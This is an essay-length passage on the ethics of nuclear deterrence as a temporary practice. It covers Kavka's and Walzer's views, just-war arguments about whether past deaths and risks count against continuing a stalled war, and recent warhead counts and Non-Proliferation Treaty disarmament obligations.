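McGray's argument makes the bishops consistent and explains why their permission had to be temporary. But it describes a policy that the United States may never have had, and McGray admits that giving up any intention to retaliate in kind might be a significant change. The missile crews are also a problem for the argument, because the armed forces train them not to be undecided. If McMahan is right that deterrence can't work without such crews, McGray has shown at most that the president could have no wrongful intention, whereas the bishops were judging the whole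 policy.

Barrie Paskins defended a slow exit from deterrence without denying the intention behind it. McMahan reports that Paskins compared deterrence to a married man's affair with a mistress who depends on it so much that she might kill herself if he left. The affair is wrong, but ending it abruptly would also be wrong. Paskins therefore recommended deep unilateral cuts in Western arsenals, not immediate abolition. McMahan answers that somebody who really thought deterrence as wrong as nuclear war would not let a government withdraw from it gradually, any more than he would let it destroy cities at a declining rate. This is a fair answer to an absolutist, but Paskins's comparison still works for people who think that the intention is seriously wrong and that consequences also count.

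### Kavka's case for a wrongful intention

Kavka gave up the claim that it is always wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. In an article first published in 1978, he described a government that can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only if it really intends to retaliate against innocent people, because its rival would probably see through a bluff. The intention is very likely to prevent the attack, and its expected benefits far exceed its expected harm. But if the attack came anyway, the government would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliating would kill millions and could endanger the whole human race. Kavka concluded that the government would be right to form the intention but wrong to act on it.

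People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, because an intention seldom has any other important effect. But a deterrent intention also changes what the rival does, and if it succeeds, the occasion for retaliation never comes. The government may have no wish to retaliate. To prevent something terrible, it accepts a small risk of doing something terrible itself, and Kavka thinks that even many people who regard killing the innocent as absolutely forbidden can accept a small risk of doing it.

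James Sterba objected that a robber also expects his threat to succeed and intends to shoot only if his victim refuses to hand over the money, yet his intention is plainly wrong. Kavka replied that the robber isn't preventing any injustice. If the victim had stolen the money from him, and he needed it back at once to pay for an operation that would save his child's life, it would be much less clear that forming the intention was wrong. The example weakens the rule against wrongful intentions, though some people will still feel that the father may threaten to shoot only if he is bluffing.

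Dworkin's objection does not depend on intentions alone. He argued that people who threaten retaliation must be able to justify the policy to those it endangers by showing that those people benefit from it overall. Kavka calls this too strict. Societies accept quarantines, which may be bad for the sick people they confine, and cars, which endanger people who never drive, because others benefit enough. But a society can compensate the people it quarantines, and those who don't drive can usually vote on traffic laws. A child in Leningrad could neither vote on American targeting nor claim compensation for it, so Kavka's examples don't fully answer Dworkin.

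Kavka found some of his own conclusions hard to accept. A rational and morally good leader can't decide to have the intention to retaliate, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. To acquire it she would have to make herself a worse person, perhaps through re-education. Kavka also suggested that the nuclear powers might already have such an intention, in which case it could be wrong for them to reform themselves, since they would lose the intention that keeps the peace.

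This is awkward for anyone who wants deterrence to be temporary. For as long as the policy lasted, the government would have to keep its officers willing to commit mass killing while remaining decent enough itself to want to end the policy. The longer the policy lasts, the more generations of officers the government has to train to be willing.

His argument also depends on facts that can change. He expected few cases to meet his conditions because bluffing is usually a promising alternative, but he noted that many strategists think nuclear deterrence requires a real intention. If a rival became less hostile, or a non-nuclear defence became good enough, the intention would no longer be necessary and the usual rule against it would apply again.

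Supporters of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez can reply that no calculation of this kind could justify an intention to kill the innocent. McMahan thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If the rule against the intention has exceptions, a government can argue that deterrence is one of them. If it has none, running a successful deterrent is as wrong as fighting a nuclear war. They can deny that this second conclusion follows, because a rule can have no exceptions even if some breaches of it are worse than others. McMahan's example of Incertia is harder for them to answer, since it doesn't depend on whether the rule has exceptions.

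James Turner Johnson, in a review titled *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, found the book so compelling within its own framework that "it hardly matters that it is wrong". He objected that its authors had confused the absolute command not to kill the innocent with a principle that has a particular history and practical origins.

### Walzer's permanent emergency

Walzer agreed that it is wrong to threaten mass murder. He imagined a state that tried to prevent murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. We would find this repugnant even if the threat worked so well that the police never killed anyone. He thought nuclear deterrence was wrong for the same reason, but he did not tell governments to give it up.

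Walzer's reason comes from his account of supreme emergency, a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. In a supreme emergency, a political community may override the rules that protect innocent people. Walzer requires that the danger be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, far worse than an ordinary defeat, and that the community have no other way to save itself.

Walzer's main example is the British decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. Nazi rule was an immeasurable evil, and after the fall of France a German victory seemed close. Bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon, and at night they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. Walzer thought British leaders might have been right to choose the "determinate crime" of killing civilians over the risk of a Nazi victory. He dated the emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942.

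He argued that nuclear weapons have put every country with a nuclear enemy in such danger. An enemy who is willing to use the bomb can destroy or dominate a country that has none, and conventional forces can't prevent this. Neither side can bring about joint disarmament alone, so each threatens the other. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", he wrote, and deterrence is a bad way to cope with it, but there may be no practical alternative.

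Walzer also wrote that "we threaten evil in order not to do it", which McMahan considers absurd because a government that wants to be sure of never using nuclear weapons can get rid of them. This is a good objection to the sentence, but Walzer's main claim, that a country with a nuclear enemy has no other defence, doesn't depend on that sentence.

Walzer and Quinlan would often have given a government the same advice, but Quinlan thought a government that took it acted rightly, while Walzer thought such a government did something wrong that it might have been unable to avoid.

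### Dirty hands and what remains owed

Walzer had already written about wrongs of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he adapted the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The phrase describes a politician who does the right thing in the circumstances but is still guilty of a moral wrong.

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a leader who won office by promising to end a colonial war and who believes that torture is always wrong. His police have captured a rebel who probably knows where his comrades have hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours. The leader orders the police to torture the rebel. Walzer thinks that the leader should give this order, and that he is guilty afterwards.

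A utilitarian would say that if the order was right, the leader has nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer answers with a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who justifies an act denies that he was at fault, while someone who excuses it admits the fault and explains why he committed it. People who break an important moral rule for good reasons usually do both, and they don't talk as if the rule no longer applied.

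The guilt also has practical consequences. Walzer distrusted politicians who announce how much they suffer for their decisions, because a man whose only punishment is private anguish decides for himself how severe it is. He preferred an idea from Catholic teaching, that a person who has committed a definite crime should receive a definite penalty, after which his hands are clean again. In the fourth century, Saint Basil suggested that soldiers who had killed in war might abstain from communion for three years. Walzer also cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still have to make reparations.

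It is harder to say what a government owes for practising deterrence. The state can compensate the man in the police cell for his injury, but Walzer thought that deterrence did not injure or confine the people it threatened, who went on with their ordinary lives. McMahan disagreed, and counted among its victims people whom the fear had harmed psychologically and poor people who might have benefited from the money spent on it. A government could do something for these victims, but it would still owe something to everyone else it threatens, mainly an end to the threat.

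A government that practises deterrence also can't settle the matter by accepting a punishment. Unlike the leader who ordered the torture, who committed one crime on one day, it repeats its threat every day, so its hands can't be clean until it stops. Regret doesn't help much either if it only makes the next year of the same policy easier to accept.

### Whether an emergency can last for decades

Britain's emergency lasted about two years on Walzer's dates. The nuclear one, counted from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, has lasted 77. Its length doesn't refute him, because a town besieged for ten years is still in danger in the tenth. But he required the danger to be imminent, and the two dangers are imminent in different senses. In 1941 people had reason to expect a German victory soon. A nuclear attack could arrive within an hour on any day, but on most days nobody has much reason to expect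 one.

Walzer himself took likelihood into account, writing that the more certain a German victory seemed without the bombing, the easier the bombing was to justify. A government that invokes a nuclear emergency should therefore show that its rival would probably attack or blackmail it if it had no deterrent, not only that the missiles would arrive quickly.

Walzer also lowered his standard for how bad the danger must be. He defended the bombing of Germany by pointing to the unique evil of Nazism. For deterrence, he did not require the Soviet Union to be evil in that way, only that surrender would mean losing values central to a country's life as an independent state. Many countries have feared that loss, and he would not have let most of them bomb cities to prevent it. The difference may be that deterrence threatens civilians whereas bombing kills them, but then much of the justification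 comes from the threat being milder than killing, rather than from the emergency.

Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether the exemption is neutral, so that a country's enemies could use it too. Walzer accepted that they could in the case of nuclear weapons. He thought each new balance of terror was justified, or not, in the same way as the first. If so, a dictator who faces a nuclear neighbour can claim the exemption just as a democracy can. Once he builds his bomb, other countries face an emergency and may claim the exemption themselves. Bass, in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, examined six arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons, including supreme emergency. He found most of them, and the arguments for keeping many of the existing arsenals, badly flawed, and he proposed a much stricter standard.

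Nathan Colaner objects that, with the exemption, just-war theory appears to imply both that an army may never target civilians and that it sometimes may. Defenders can reply that an exception for rare emergencies leaves the rule in force the rest of the time. This reply is much weaker if the emergency is permanent, because the rule against threatening civilians would then never apply between nuclear rivals.

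Hendrickson (*In Defense of Realism*) notes that Walzer accepted deterrence in the 1970s, when the Cold War had no end in sight and deterrence seemed likely to last indefinitely. But the excuse holds only if there is no other way out, and a long emergency gives people time to look for one. The leader with 24 hours to find the bombs had no time to negotiate a peace first, but a government that has practised deterrence for thirty years has had ample time to try the alternatives, as Okin demands.

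Walzer applied a similar standard to the end of the Second World War. He argued that by the summer of 1945 the United States no longer faced a supreme emergency and owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation. President Truman used the atomic bomb without making that attempt, which Walzer called a double crime. An emergency can therefore last for decades and still excuse a threat, but only while the danger is real and those making the threat keep looking for another way to meet it.

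### What each view says about a stall

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez hold that deterrence is impermissible whether disarmament talks stall or resume, because progress never made it permissible to intend to kill the innocent. A treaty that halved every arsenal would still leave people ready to kill the innocent with the remaining weapons. The missile crew officer wondered in 2000 whether he still had the Church's permission. In their view, he never had it, and he should resign whether or not the latest talks succeed.

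The absolute view is easy to apply because nobody has to decide how much progress is enough. But it gives less guidance once a government has refused to renounce its weapons. Even then, the government could reduce the danger of accidents or remove missiles that it would have to fire quickly or lose. Supporters of the absolute view can welcome such steps as fallback duties, as long as they don't claim that the steps make deterrence acceptable.

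Time does matter somewhat in McMahan's argument from risk. Each extra year exposes people to a further chance that their government will commit mass murder in their name, and a stall adds years. Similarly, McGray defended remaining in an occasion of sin, but only for a while longer. If nobody is working on a way out, the delay is hard to call temporary.

In Walzer's view, a stall makes the duty to find a way out more pressing. He wrote that supreme emergency is "never a stable position", and that governments must seize opportunities to escape it and even take risks to do so. If formal talks have failed, a government can't just wait for them to restart. It has to look for other openings, such as a first step it can take alone and reverse if its rival doesn't respond.

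Walzer also differs from people who only compare outcomes, because he holds that a government has a duty to take risks. Suppose a rival offers a disarmament treaty with imperfect inspections, and signing it would be slightly more dangerous than carrying on. Someone who judges only by expected harm would refuse. Walzer might tell the government to sign, because carrying on also means continuing to threaten innocent people. He did not say how large a risk the government must accept, so a cautious one could agree with him and still find every offer too dangerous.

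## Whether past failures count: just-war arguments about ending a stalled war

Walzer told governments to take risks to escape a permanent emergency, but he did not say how they should count the harm and danger their policy has already caused. Philosophers have worked on that question mainly for wars in which people keep dying while victory becomes more and more remote.

### Tests for starting a war and for continuing it

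Just-war theory sets several tests that a war must pass before a government may start it, and four matter here. The war must have a just cause, such as repelling an invasion, and a reasonable chance of success. It must be a last resort, so the government must first have tried less destructive means. It must also be proportionate, meaning its harm must not outweigh the good it achieves. A war can pass one test and fail another. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that a war may be proportionate even though milder means would have achieved the same result, or it may be the only way to get a result that isn't worth the destruction.

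Theorists applied these tests to the decision to start a war. They had separate rules for how to fight one and, more recently, for what the winners owe afterwards. In *Jus ex Bello* (2008), Darrel Moellendorf argued that the theory did not cover whether and how to end a war already under way, and he named the missing part jus ex bello. David Rodin recalls in *Ending War* (2011) that he noticed the same gap independently.

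Moellendorf argued that a government may have to end a war it was right to start, because improbable events can leave the war without a reasonable chance of success. The government may lose a battle it was likely to win, or never get the popular support it had good reason to expect. He also argued that a government may be right to continue a war it was wrong to start. Even if the 2003 invasion of Iraq had no just cause, American troops might have acquired one some years later, if their withdrawal would have led to the collapse of the state and ethnic cleansing. He was wary of this argument because it relies on a forecast. In a poll from the summer of 2007, 65 to 70 per cent of Iraqi respondents thought the American troop surge had made security worse, which suggested that the troops might be part of the danger.

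Moellendorf's tests for continuing a war match those for starting one, except for last resort, because a government already at war can't go back and try everything else first. It must pursue diplomatic remedies, which he thought meant creating openings as well as watching for them. If the war fails the tests, the government must withdraw, though not always immediately, because it must do so in a way that keeps casualties down and spares vital infrastructure and the institutions of law and order. If it leaves behind an injustice that would have been a just cause, it must also look for ways to reduce that injustice.

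Cécile Fabre's *War Exit* (2014) added a test for wars that can now achieve only part of their aim. A country that can no longer drive an invader out completely but can still recover 90 per cent of its land may fight on if recovering that much would have justified going to war in the first place. If it could gain only a few villages, it should normally stop. Demanding complete success would be dangerous. *Ending war short of victory* (2015) points out that if only a clear and durable victory can justify the suffering of war, governments have a reason to fight until they annihilate the enemy.

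Fabre's test also applies to a practice that people defend as a temporary step toward something safer. When a government can no longer expect complete disarmament, it can ask whether the arms control it can still achieve would have justified accepting the danger at the start.

### 900 deaths and 500 more

These tests do not settle whether the deaths a war has already caused count against continuing it. In 2015 the journal *Ethics* published a set of articles on the question, including a version of Fabre's.

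Suppose a government judges that repelling an invasion would justify at most 1,000 deaths among people who have done nothing to forfeit their right to life. It goes to war with good reason to expect fewer. After 900 such deaths it has gained nothing, but its generals now understand their earlier mistake and reliably estimate that winning would cause 500 more.

On the fixed-limit view, the government must stop, because only 100 more deaths are permitted and victory would bring the total to 1,400. On the prospective view, it may continue, because victory would justify up to 1,000 further deaths and now requires only 500. This view excludes the 900 deaths that have already occurred because no later decision can undo them.

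McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, defends the prospective view, although he finds the fixed limit, which he calls the Quota View, intuitively attractive. He imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people and a bystander who can divert it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. He stipulates that saving the five would justify killing at most two people. The bystander pulls the switch, but an unforeseeable fault kills two other people nearby and leaves the trolley on course. She repairs the switch at once. If she pulls it again, she will have killed three people, which is over the limit.

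McMahan thinks the bystander may pull the switch, because she still faces the choice she faced at the start, between one death and five. He adds that a second bystander could surely repair the switch and pull it without counting the first two deaths, and that it is hard to see why it should matter which of them pulls it. Similarly, if another state could step in and win the war with 500 more deaths, it would not have to count the 900 people who had already died.

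Fabre thinks the limit should hold. If past deaths drop out of the calculation, leaders can exceed any limit as long as they can plausibly start a new count. The limit also protected the last 400 victims at the start, when the government would have had to refuse a war it expected to kill 1,400 people. On the prospective view, they lose that protection once the war has gone badly enough. But Fabre is sympathetic to restarting the count when an army acquires a new and wholly unrelated just cause, since it may then be fighting a different war. This would give a government that wanted to exceed its limit a reason to redescribe what it was fighting for.

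Rodin thought there are moral reasons both to continue and to stop in such cases. If the government fights on and wins, 1,400 people will have died for something worth 1,000 lives. If it stops, 900 will have died for nothing. The war as a whole is wrong either way, but he argued that stopping may be the worse wrong. *The War Trap*, his article in the 2015 exchange, calls this a sunk-cost dilemma, in which an agent may contribute to a project that is unjust overall because the remaining part is justified.

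Intermediate views count past deaths at less than their full weight. *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence* (2021) offers a mathematical model that covers all these positions. In its basic form, the remaining allowance is the original one minus a fraction x of the deaths so far. x is 1 on the fixed-limit view and 0 on the prospective view. If x is 0.5, the remaining allowance is 1,000 − 450 = 550 deaths, and the government may continue. If x is 0.6, the allowance is 460, and the government must stop.

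Some people would make x negative, so that past deaths enlarge the allowance. Politicians do this when they say that a country must fight on so that its soldiers will not have died in vain. McMahan thinks that victory can partly redeem the sacrifice of soldiers who died for a just cause, and that this may justify some additional harm to the enemies responsible. But he gives such redemption little or no weight against the lives of innocent people.

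### Endless renewal and the forbidden bargain

If the new campaign fails, 1,400 people will be dead, and the generals may again estimate 500 more deaths. They may give the same estimate after 1,900 deaths and after 2,400. Each estimate is below 1,000, so the prospective view permits each campaign. The government may therefore never have to stop, although it would have been wrong to start the war if it would kill 5,000 people.

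McMahan answers that a long run of honest mistakes is very unlikely. A government that keeps getting its estimates wrong is almost certainly incompetent or biased, so each failure is a further reason to distrust the next estimate. Before long, continuing would be disproportionate even on the prospective view. He also defends the prospective view in the rare case where the failures really are bad luck. Suppose a government should spend at most $1 million to save one life, and each attempt costs a penny and has a 99.99 per cent chance of success. Even if ten billion attempts have somehow failed, at a cost of $100 million, another penny would still be well spent.

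The penny example also shows what is wrong with the fixed-limit view. On that view, once 1,000 people have died, the government may not win the war at the cost of one more life, even if victory is certain. McMahan came to accept the prospective view largely because of Victor Tadros's arguments. Tadros later wrote *Past Killings and Proportionality in War* (2018), which builds on points he had made in an online discussion of Fabre's article.

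In the 2015 exchange, Moellendorf defended the fixed limit. He suggested that a government with a chance to achieve its goal with little harm beyond the limit could reassess its first calculation and conclude that the goal was worth slightly more than it had thought. Seth Lazar objects in *Moral Sunk Costs* that this only postpones the problem. If that attempt fails, the government has to raise the limit again, and after enough failures nobody can believe that the original figure was only a little too low.

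The limit may also be hard to set. *The Limited Reach of Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2025) argues that it seems impossible to establish before a war whether it will be disproportionate, and that all states would benefit from a rule exempting defensive wars from the proportionality test. If that is right, the figure of 1,000 was only a guess. But even a guess lets the government recognize when its expectations have failed. A government with no figure could let deaths rise from 900 to 5,000 without having to explain itself.

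Lazar tries to avoid both endless renewal and the forbidden bargain. He thinks there are two kinds of reason to save people. The first is the value of their lives, which doesn't fall when rescue attempts fail. The second is their claim to other people's help, which he argues weakens as others die for their sake. After several attempts, they have had a fair chance of rescue. Others may also have sacrificed more for them than they could ever sacrifice in return, and they could never compensate the victims. The case for another attempt therefore weakens with each failure, but the value of their lives keeps it from falling below a certain level.

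In the war example, the floor might be 300 deaths, and the part of the allowance above it might halve with every 1,000 deaths. After 900 deaths, the government could accept up to 675 more, so it could try the campaign that would kill 500. If that failed, the allowance would be 565 and the government could try again. After a second failure, the allowance would be 488, so the government would have to refuse a third campaign that would kill 500. But it could always accept a certain victory that would kill one person, or 200.

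The main weakness of this view is that it doesn't specify how fast the claims weaken, though Lazar thinks they are unlikely to weaken steeply. A government that chose the rate after 900 deaths could choose one that let it continue the war, so the view would restrain only a government that had committed to a rate before the war.

### From deaths to risk

A dangerous practice may kill nobody for decades, but its past burdens include the risks that people ran and survived. With the same 1 per cent annual risk as in the earlier deterrence example, the chance of disaster before an exit ten years away is 9.6 per cent. If the exit is still ten years away after 10, 20 and 30 years, the chance over the full forty years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 per cent. Officials will have asked the public to accept the 9.6 per cent risk four times without ever asking it to accept the 33 per cent total.

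On the fixed-limit view, a public that agreed to a total risk of 10 per cent had used up nearly all of it after the first decade, so the practice should have stopped then. On the prospective view, only future risk matters, because the risks of the first thirty years are over.

Past risk seems easier to set aside than past deaths. The 900 people in the war example lost their lives, whereas people who lived through thirty safe years may have lost little except peace of mind. Here too, the fixed limit would require the public to give up a practice in the eleventh year even if the exit was certain to come within months, at a further risk of less than 1 per cent.

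A practice with a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster still has a risk of about 33 per cent over forty years. If a hundred countries each ran such a practice independently for that long, about 33 would suffer the disaster. Officials in the other 67 could point to forty years without one. That record would be weak evidence that the practice was safer than people had feared, because a practice with a 1 per cent annual risk gets through forty years without disaster about two times out of three.

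The people involved also change over forty years. Lazar argues that if a completely new group needs rescue, earlier sacrifices for other people don't weaken its claim, so long-term policies can more often disregard sunk costs. This only partly helps defenders of a stalled practice, because newcomers may have a fresh claim to whatever protection the practice gives, but they also bear its risk and never accepted the original promise of an exit in ten years.

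### What a failed forecast does to the next one

Rodin proposed that a government that has misjudged the cost of a war should have to meet a much higher standard of evidence when it revises its estimate. He observed that professional soldiers have a can-do attitude that often leads them to believe in "one more push", however bad the situation is.

Trust in forecasters can fall quickly. If, for example, good forecasters' ten-year predictions come true 80 per cent of the time and bad forecasters' 20 per cent of the time, and the public begins 80 per cent sure that its forecasters are good, it should give their first prediction a 68 per cent chance of coming true. After one failure, it should think them as likely to be bad as good, and give the next prediction a 50 per cent chance. That chance falls to 32 per cent after two failures and 24 per cent after three.

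This matters even to someone who ignores the past risk, because what counts is the chance of disaster before the exit arrives, however long that takes. Call the risk in each decade r and the chance that a decade without disaster ends in the exit e. The chance that a decade brings neither is (1 − r)(1 − e), and then the situation repeats. The total chance of disaster is therefore r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − e)). With r at 9.6 per cent, the total depends heavily on the forecasters:

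| Chance that each decade ends in the exit | Chance of disaster before the exit |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| 68 per cent | 13.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 17.5 per cent |
| 24 per cent | 31 per cent |

If stopping is safe and reaching the exit is worth a 15 per cent risk of disaster, the public should agree to the practice at the start and refuse to extend it after the first failed forecast. This follows on the prospective view, which does not count the first decade's risk against the practice. Officials who present the next ten years as another 9.6 per cent risk assume that the exit is certain this time.

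How much a failed forecast lowers trust in the forecasters should depend on why it failed. If they can show exactly what they got wrong, and outsiders agree that they have corrected it, one failure may lower trust only a little. The generals in the war example were in this position, but only by assumption. Real generals usually believe they have learned from their mistakes, whether or not they have.

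Lazar thinks there are reasons to stop besides distrust. He imagines a lever that stops the trolley safely half the time. Otherwise it sends the trolley round a loop, where it kills one person and heads for the five again. Everyone knows these odds, so a failure gives no reason to revise them. Someone who keeps pulling until the trolley stops will kill one person on average, but about once in a thousand times she will kill ten or more. On the prospective view, if she was right to pull the lever the first time, she is right to pull it the eleventh time, after ten people have died. Lazar thinks that by some point she must stop. McMahan would suspect that this intuition comes from real life, where ten failures would show that something was wrong with the lever.

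### Pleading a situation of one's own making

A government may be to blame for more than a poor forecast. It may have started a war unjustly, or let negotiations lapse, and then argue that stopping has become too dangerous. Rodin compares it to a squatter who knocks over a candle in somebody else's house. He has no right to be there and ought to leave, but while the house is burning he ought to stay and put the fire out. His fault strengthens this fallback duty, and fulfilling it doesn't make his occupation lawful. But if he wants to stay because he is expecting an important letter, he has to leave and bear the loss.

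Rodin thought the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan were wrong, but he concluded that the United States and its allies had to remain in both countries for a time to prevent anarchy. He denied, however, that they could continue the war in Afghanistan to avoid the damage defeat would do to their strategic position. He noted that the philosopher Tony Coady had treated nuclear deterrence as a similar problem of how to get out of an immoral policy. By Rodin's standard, a government that had neglected disarmament could argue that giving up its weapons overnight would expose innocent people to attack, but not that it would lose influence or had already paid for new submarines.

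Fabre asks whom continuing the war would protect. The government should stop if those people are responsible for the original wrong, or presumably consented to it, because they have a weaker claim than the innocent people whom further fighting would kill. It may have good reason to continue if the people protected are innocent third parties. Fabre argues that a country whose unjust war against one neighbour discourages another from invading may not keep killing the first neighbour's people for that purpose. She allows a possible exception if the invasion would bring something like genocide on a population mostly not responsible for the war.

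Allowing such pleas may encourage leaders to start something unjust in the hope of gaining a good reason to continue. Fabre accepts this but replies that leaders who start unjust wars remain liable to punishment, even if they may then be right to keep fighting. Similarly, a stalled practice can continue for as long as a sudden stop would be dangerous, while the people who caused the stall lose their posts.

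That would also help with an odd consequence of Lazar's view. He suggests that deaths caused by incompetent rescuers should count less against the people awaiting rescue, because they never had a proper attempt. A government that lost 900 lives through incompetence would then have a larger allowance of deaths left than one that lost as many while fighting well. This is fair to the people who need protection, but the same incompetence is a reason to expect the next campaign to lose far more than 500 lives, so it may be right for the war to continue only under someone else's command.

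### What would settle the dispute

The dispute would matter less if leaders planned for failure before they began. Rodin argues that a war should be worth its expected harm plus the harm of a possible defeat, because once the war has started, avoiding defeat becomes another reason to continue. Lazar adds that anyone who may need several attempts should ask whether they would stop when they should, and that doubt about this can be a reason not to start.

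The philosopher David Wasserman raised a related worry about the prospective view. A government that thinks its war is worth at most 1,000 deaths may already be planning what to do if it has to exceed that limit, which looks like bad faith. McMahan concedes that the worry has some force but compares such a government to a switch operator who sensibly learns how to repair the switch. The comparison would be more persuasive if the government published its plan, because people would then know from the start that the count of deaths might begin again and could decide whether to accept those terms.

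Records of similar wars and projects could help show whether a missed forecast makes the next one unreliable, since that question is partly factual. Lazar uses a thought experiment to address a question that no record could settle, which is whether past losses matter even when they are no evidence about the future. Five people are in danger on each of two tracks, and both groups have the same odds of rescue. Three people have already died trying to save the first group, and nobody has yet tried to save the second. A bystander can try to save only one group. If past deaths are irrelevant, she has no reason to prefer either, but Lazar thinks she has a stronger reason to help the second.

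People who defend a stalled practice could try the same test on two equally useful practices, only one of which may continue. Each has a 1 per cent annual risk and an exit promised in ten years, but one is new and the other is on its fourth such promise. Someone who prefers the new one only because they distrust the fourth promise can hold the prospective view. If they would still prefer it once convinced that both promises were equally reliable, they think that thirty years of danger count against asking for another ten.

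## How to tell that progress has stalled, and who should judge

A failed forecast is a reason to distrust the next one, but people often disagree about whether a forecast has failed. Governments have promised for more than fifty years to negotiate an end to nuclear weapons. American regulators licensed reactors for decades in the expectation that somebody would build a permanent store for the waste. In both cases officials could point to real work, and critics could answer that the goal was no closer.

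### Fewer warheads, but more of them usable

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. By January 2026 it had fallen by roughly five-sixths, to about 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

This total includes warheads that have left service and are waiting for technicians to take them apart. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), counts them separately from the military stockpiles, which hold the warheads that armed forces could use:

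| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military stockpiles | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Retired warheads | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads fell by 54 during the year, while the number of usable warheads rose by 131. Kristensen and Korda find that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired. Dismantling these weapons is worthwhile because it prevents them from being stolen, but it doesn't reduce the number of usable warheads.

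Even one year's change is open to dispute. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 extra usable warheads, and Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian increase partly to a reassessment based on new information. The 2026 figures also include 80 retired French warheads that the 2025 figures leave out, although Kristensen and colleagues think France took the last of them off its submarines in late 2023. Without those 80 warheads, the total would have fallen by 134.

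A defender of the nuclear powers can read the whole record as slow progress. Nobody promised to disarm at a steady rate, and the easiest cuts naturally came first. Weapons also wear out, and a government that expects to negotiate for another twenty years needs weapons that work safely in the meantime. The United States had planned to replace its Minuteman III missiles in the mid-2030s, but the new missile is at least four years late, so the old ones will stay in service until at least 2050.

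A critic can answer that the progress ended long ago, since most of the reduction came in the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda say that modernisation now goes well beyond maintenance, and that most of the nine nuclear-armed states deployed new nuclear-capable systems in 2025. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. In March 2026 President Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the French arsenal (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

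The two readings use different starting points. The number of warheads has fallen by an average of about 1,450 a year since 1986, but by only 54 in the latest year, or 134 without the French recount. At the latest year's two rates, eliminating every warhead would take about 226 or 91 years, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising before long.

The recent rate of progress is a better guide than total progress to whether a temporary permission still holds. An authority that built five of the six piers of a new bridge in the 1990s and has built nothing since has made a lot of progress but is no longer making any. Its early work deserves credit and shows that it can build piers, but people who cross the old bridge today need to know whether anyone is building the sixth.

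### A duty to disarm without a date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids its other members to acquire them. In return, Article VI requires every member to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. On a lenient reading, a government complies as long as it keeps negotiating sincerely.

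The International Court of Justice (1996) rejected that reading. The United Nations General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, and the judges divided sharply over the answer. But all of them, including judges from the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, agreed that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. They called this "an obligation to achieve a precise result".

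In the Court's view, thirty years of honest but fruitless talks would not fulfil the duty. However, the Court set no date by which the talks had to succeed, and its opinion was advisory. It also declined to judge the policy of deterrence. A nuclear power can therefore accept that it must achieve a result while maintaining that the result is not yet overdue.

Disarmament also depends on several governments, so each can blame the others. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the American delegation criticised China's build-up, and the Chinese delegation accused Washington of shifting its responsibilities onto other countries. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia and China both regretted that the United States had failed to negotiate a successor to New START.

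A government's offers are better evidence of its effort than its speeches. Before New START expired in February 2026, President Putin offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that included China. Including China has some logic, since it is adding warheads faster than any other country, but keeping the old limits for a year would not have prevented talks with it. By December, no negotiations with Russia or China had begun.

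Article X of the NPT required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for a further fixed period or periods, as the president of the NPT Review Conference (1995) reminded delegates. Many states without nuclear weapons were disappointed with the pace of disarmament. According to Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, they feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever.

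Indonesia and South Africa proposed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) continue indefinitely in exchange for its members adopting a programme of disarmament and strengthening the conferences that reviewed the treaty every five years. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". Under the NPT Review Conference's *Decisions and resolution adopted by the Conference* (1995), future reviews were to evaluate results, including whether members had kept their undertakings, and to identify where to seek further progress.

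Members still disagree about what they agreed to. The Acronym Institute records that many have argued the extension was conditional on the other decisions. The text of the extension "emphasizes" those decisions but does not say what happens if states ignore them. As with the pope's "a step on the way", it is hard to read a condition into the text because the word "only" is missing.

The states without weapons gave up the threat of letting the treaty expire, but those most worried about nuclear weapons had good reason not to carry it out. The expiry date applied to the agreement that limited the danger. If the treaty had lapsed, the nuclear powers would have kept their weapons and every other member would have been free to build some.

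The disarmament programme of 1995 set one firm deadline, September 1996, for finishing negotiations on a nuclear test ban. Negotiators met it, although the ban has still not come into force. The programme also called for "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals, but gave no date by which those efforts should succeed.

### Reviewers who must agree with the people under review

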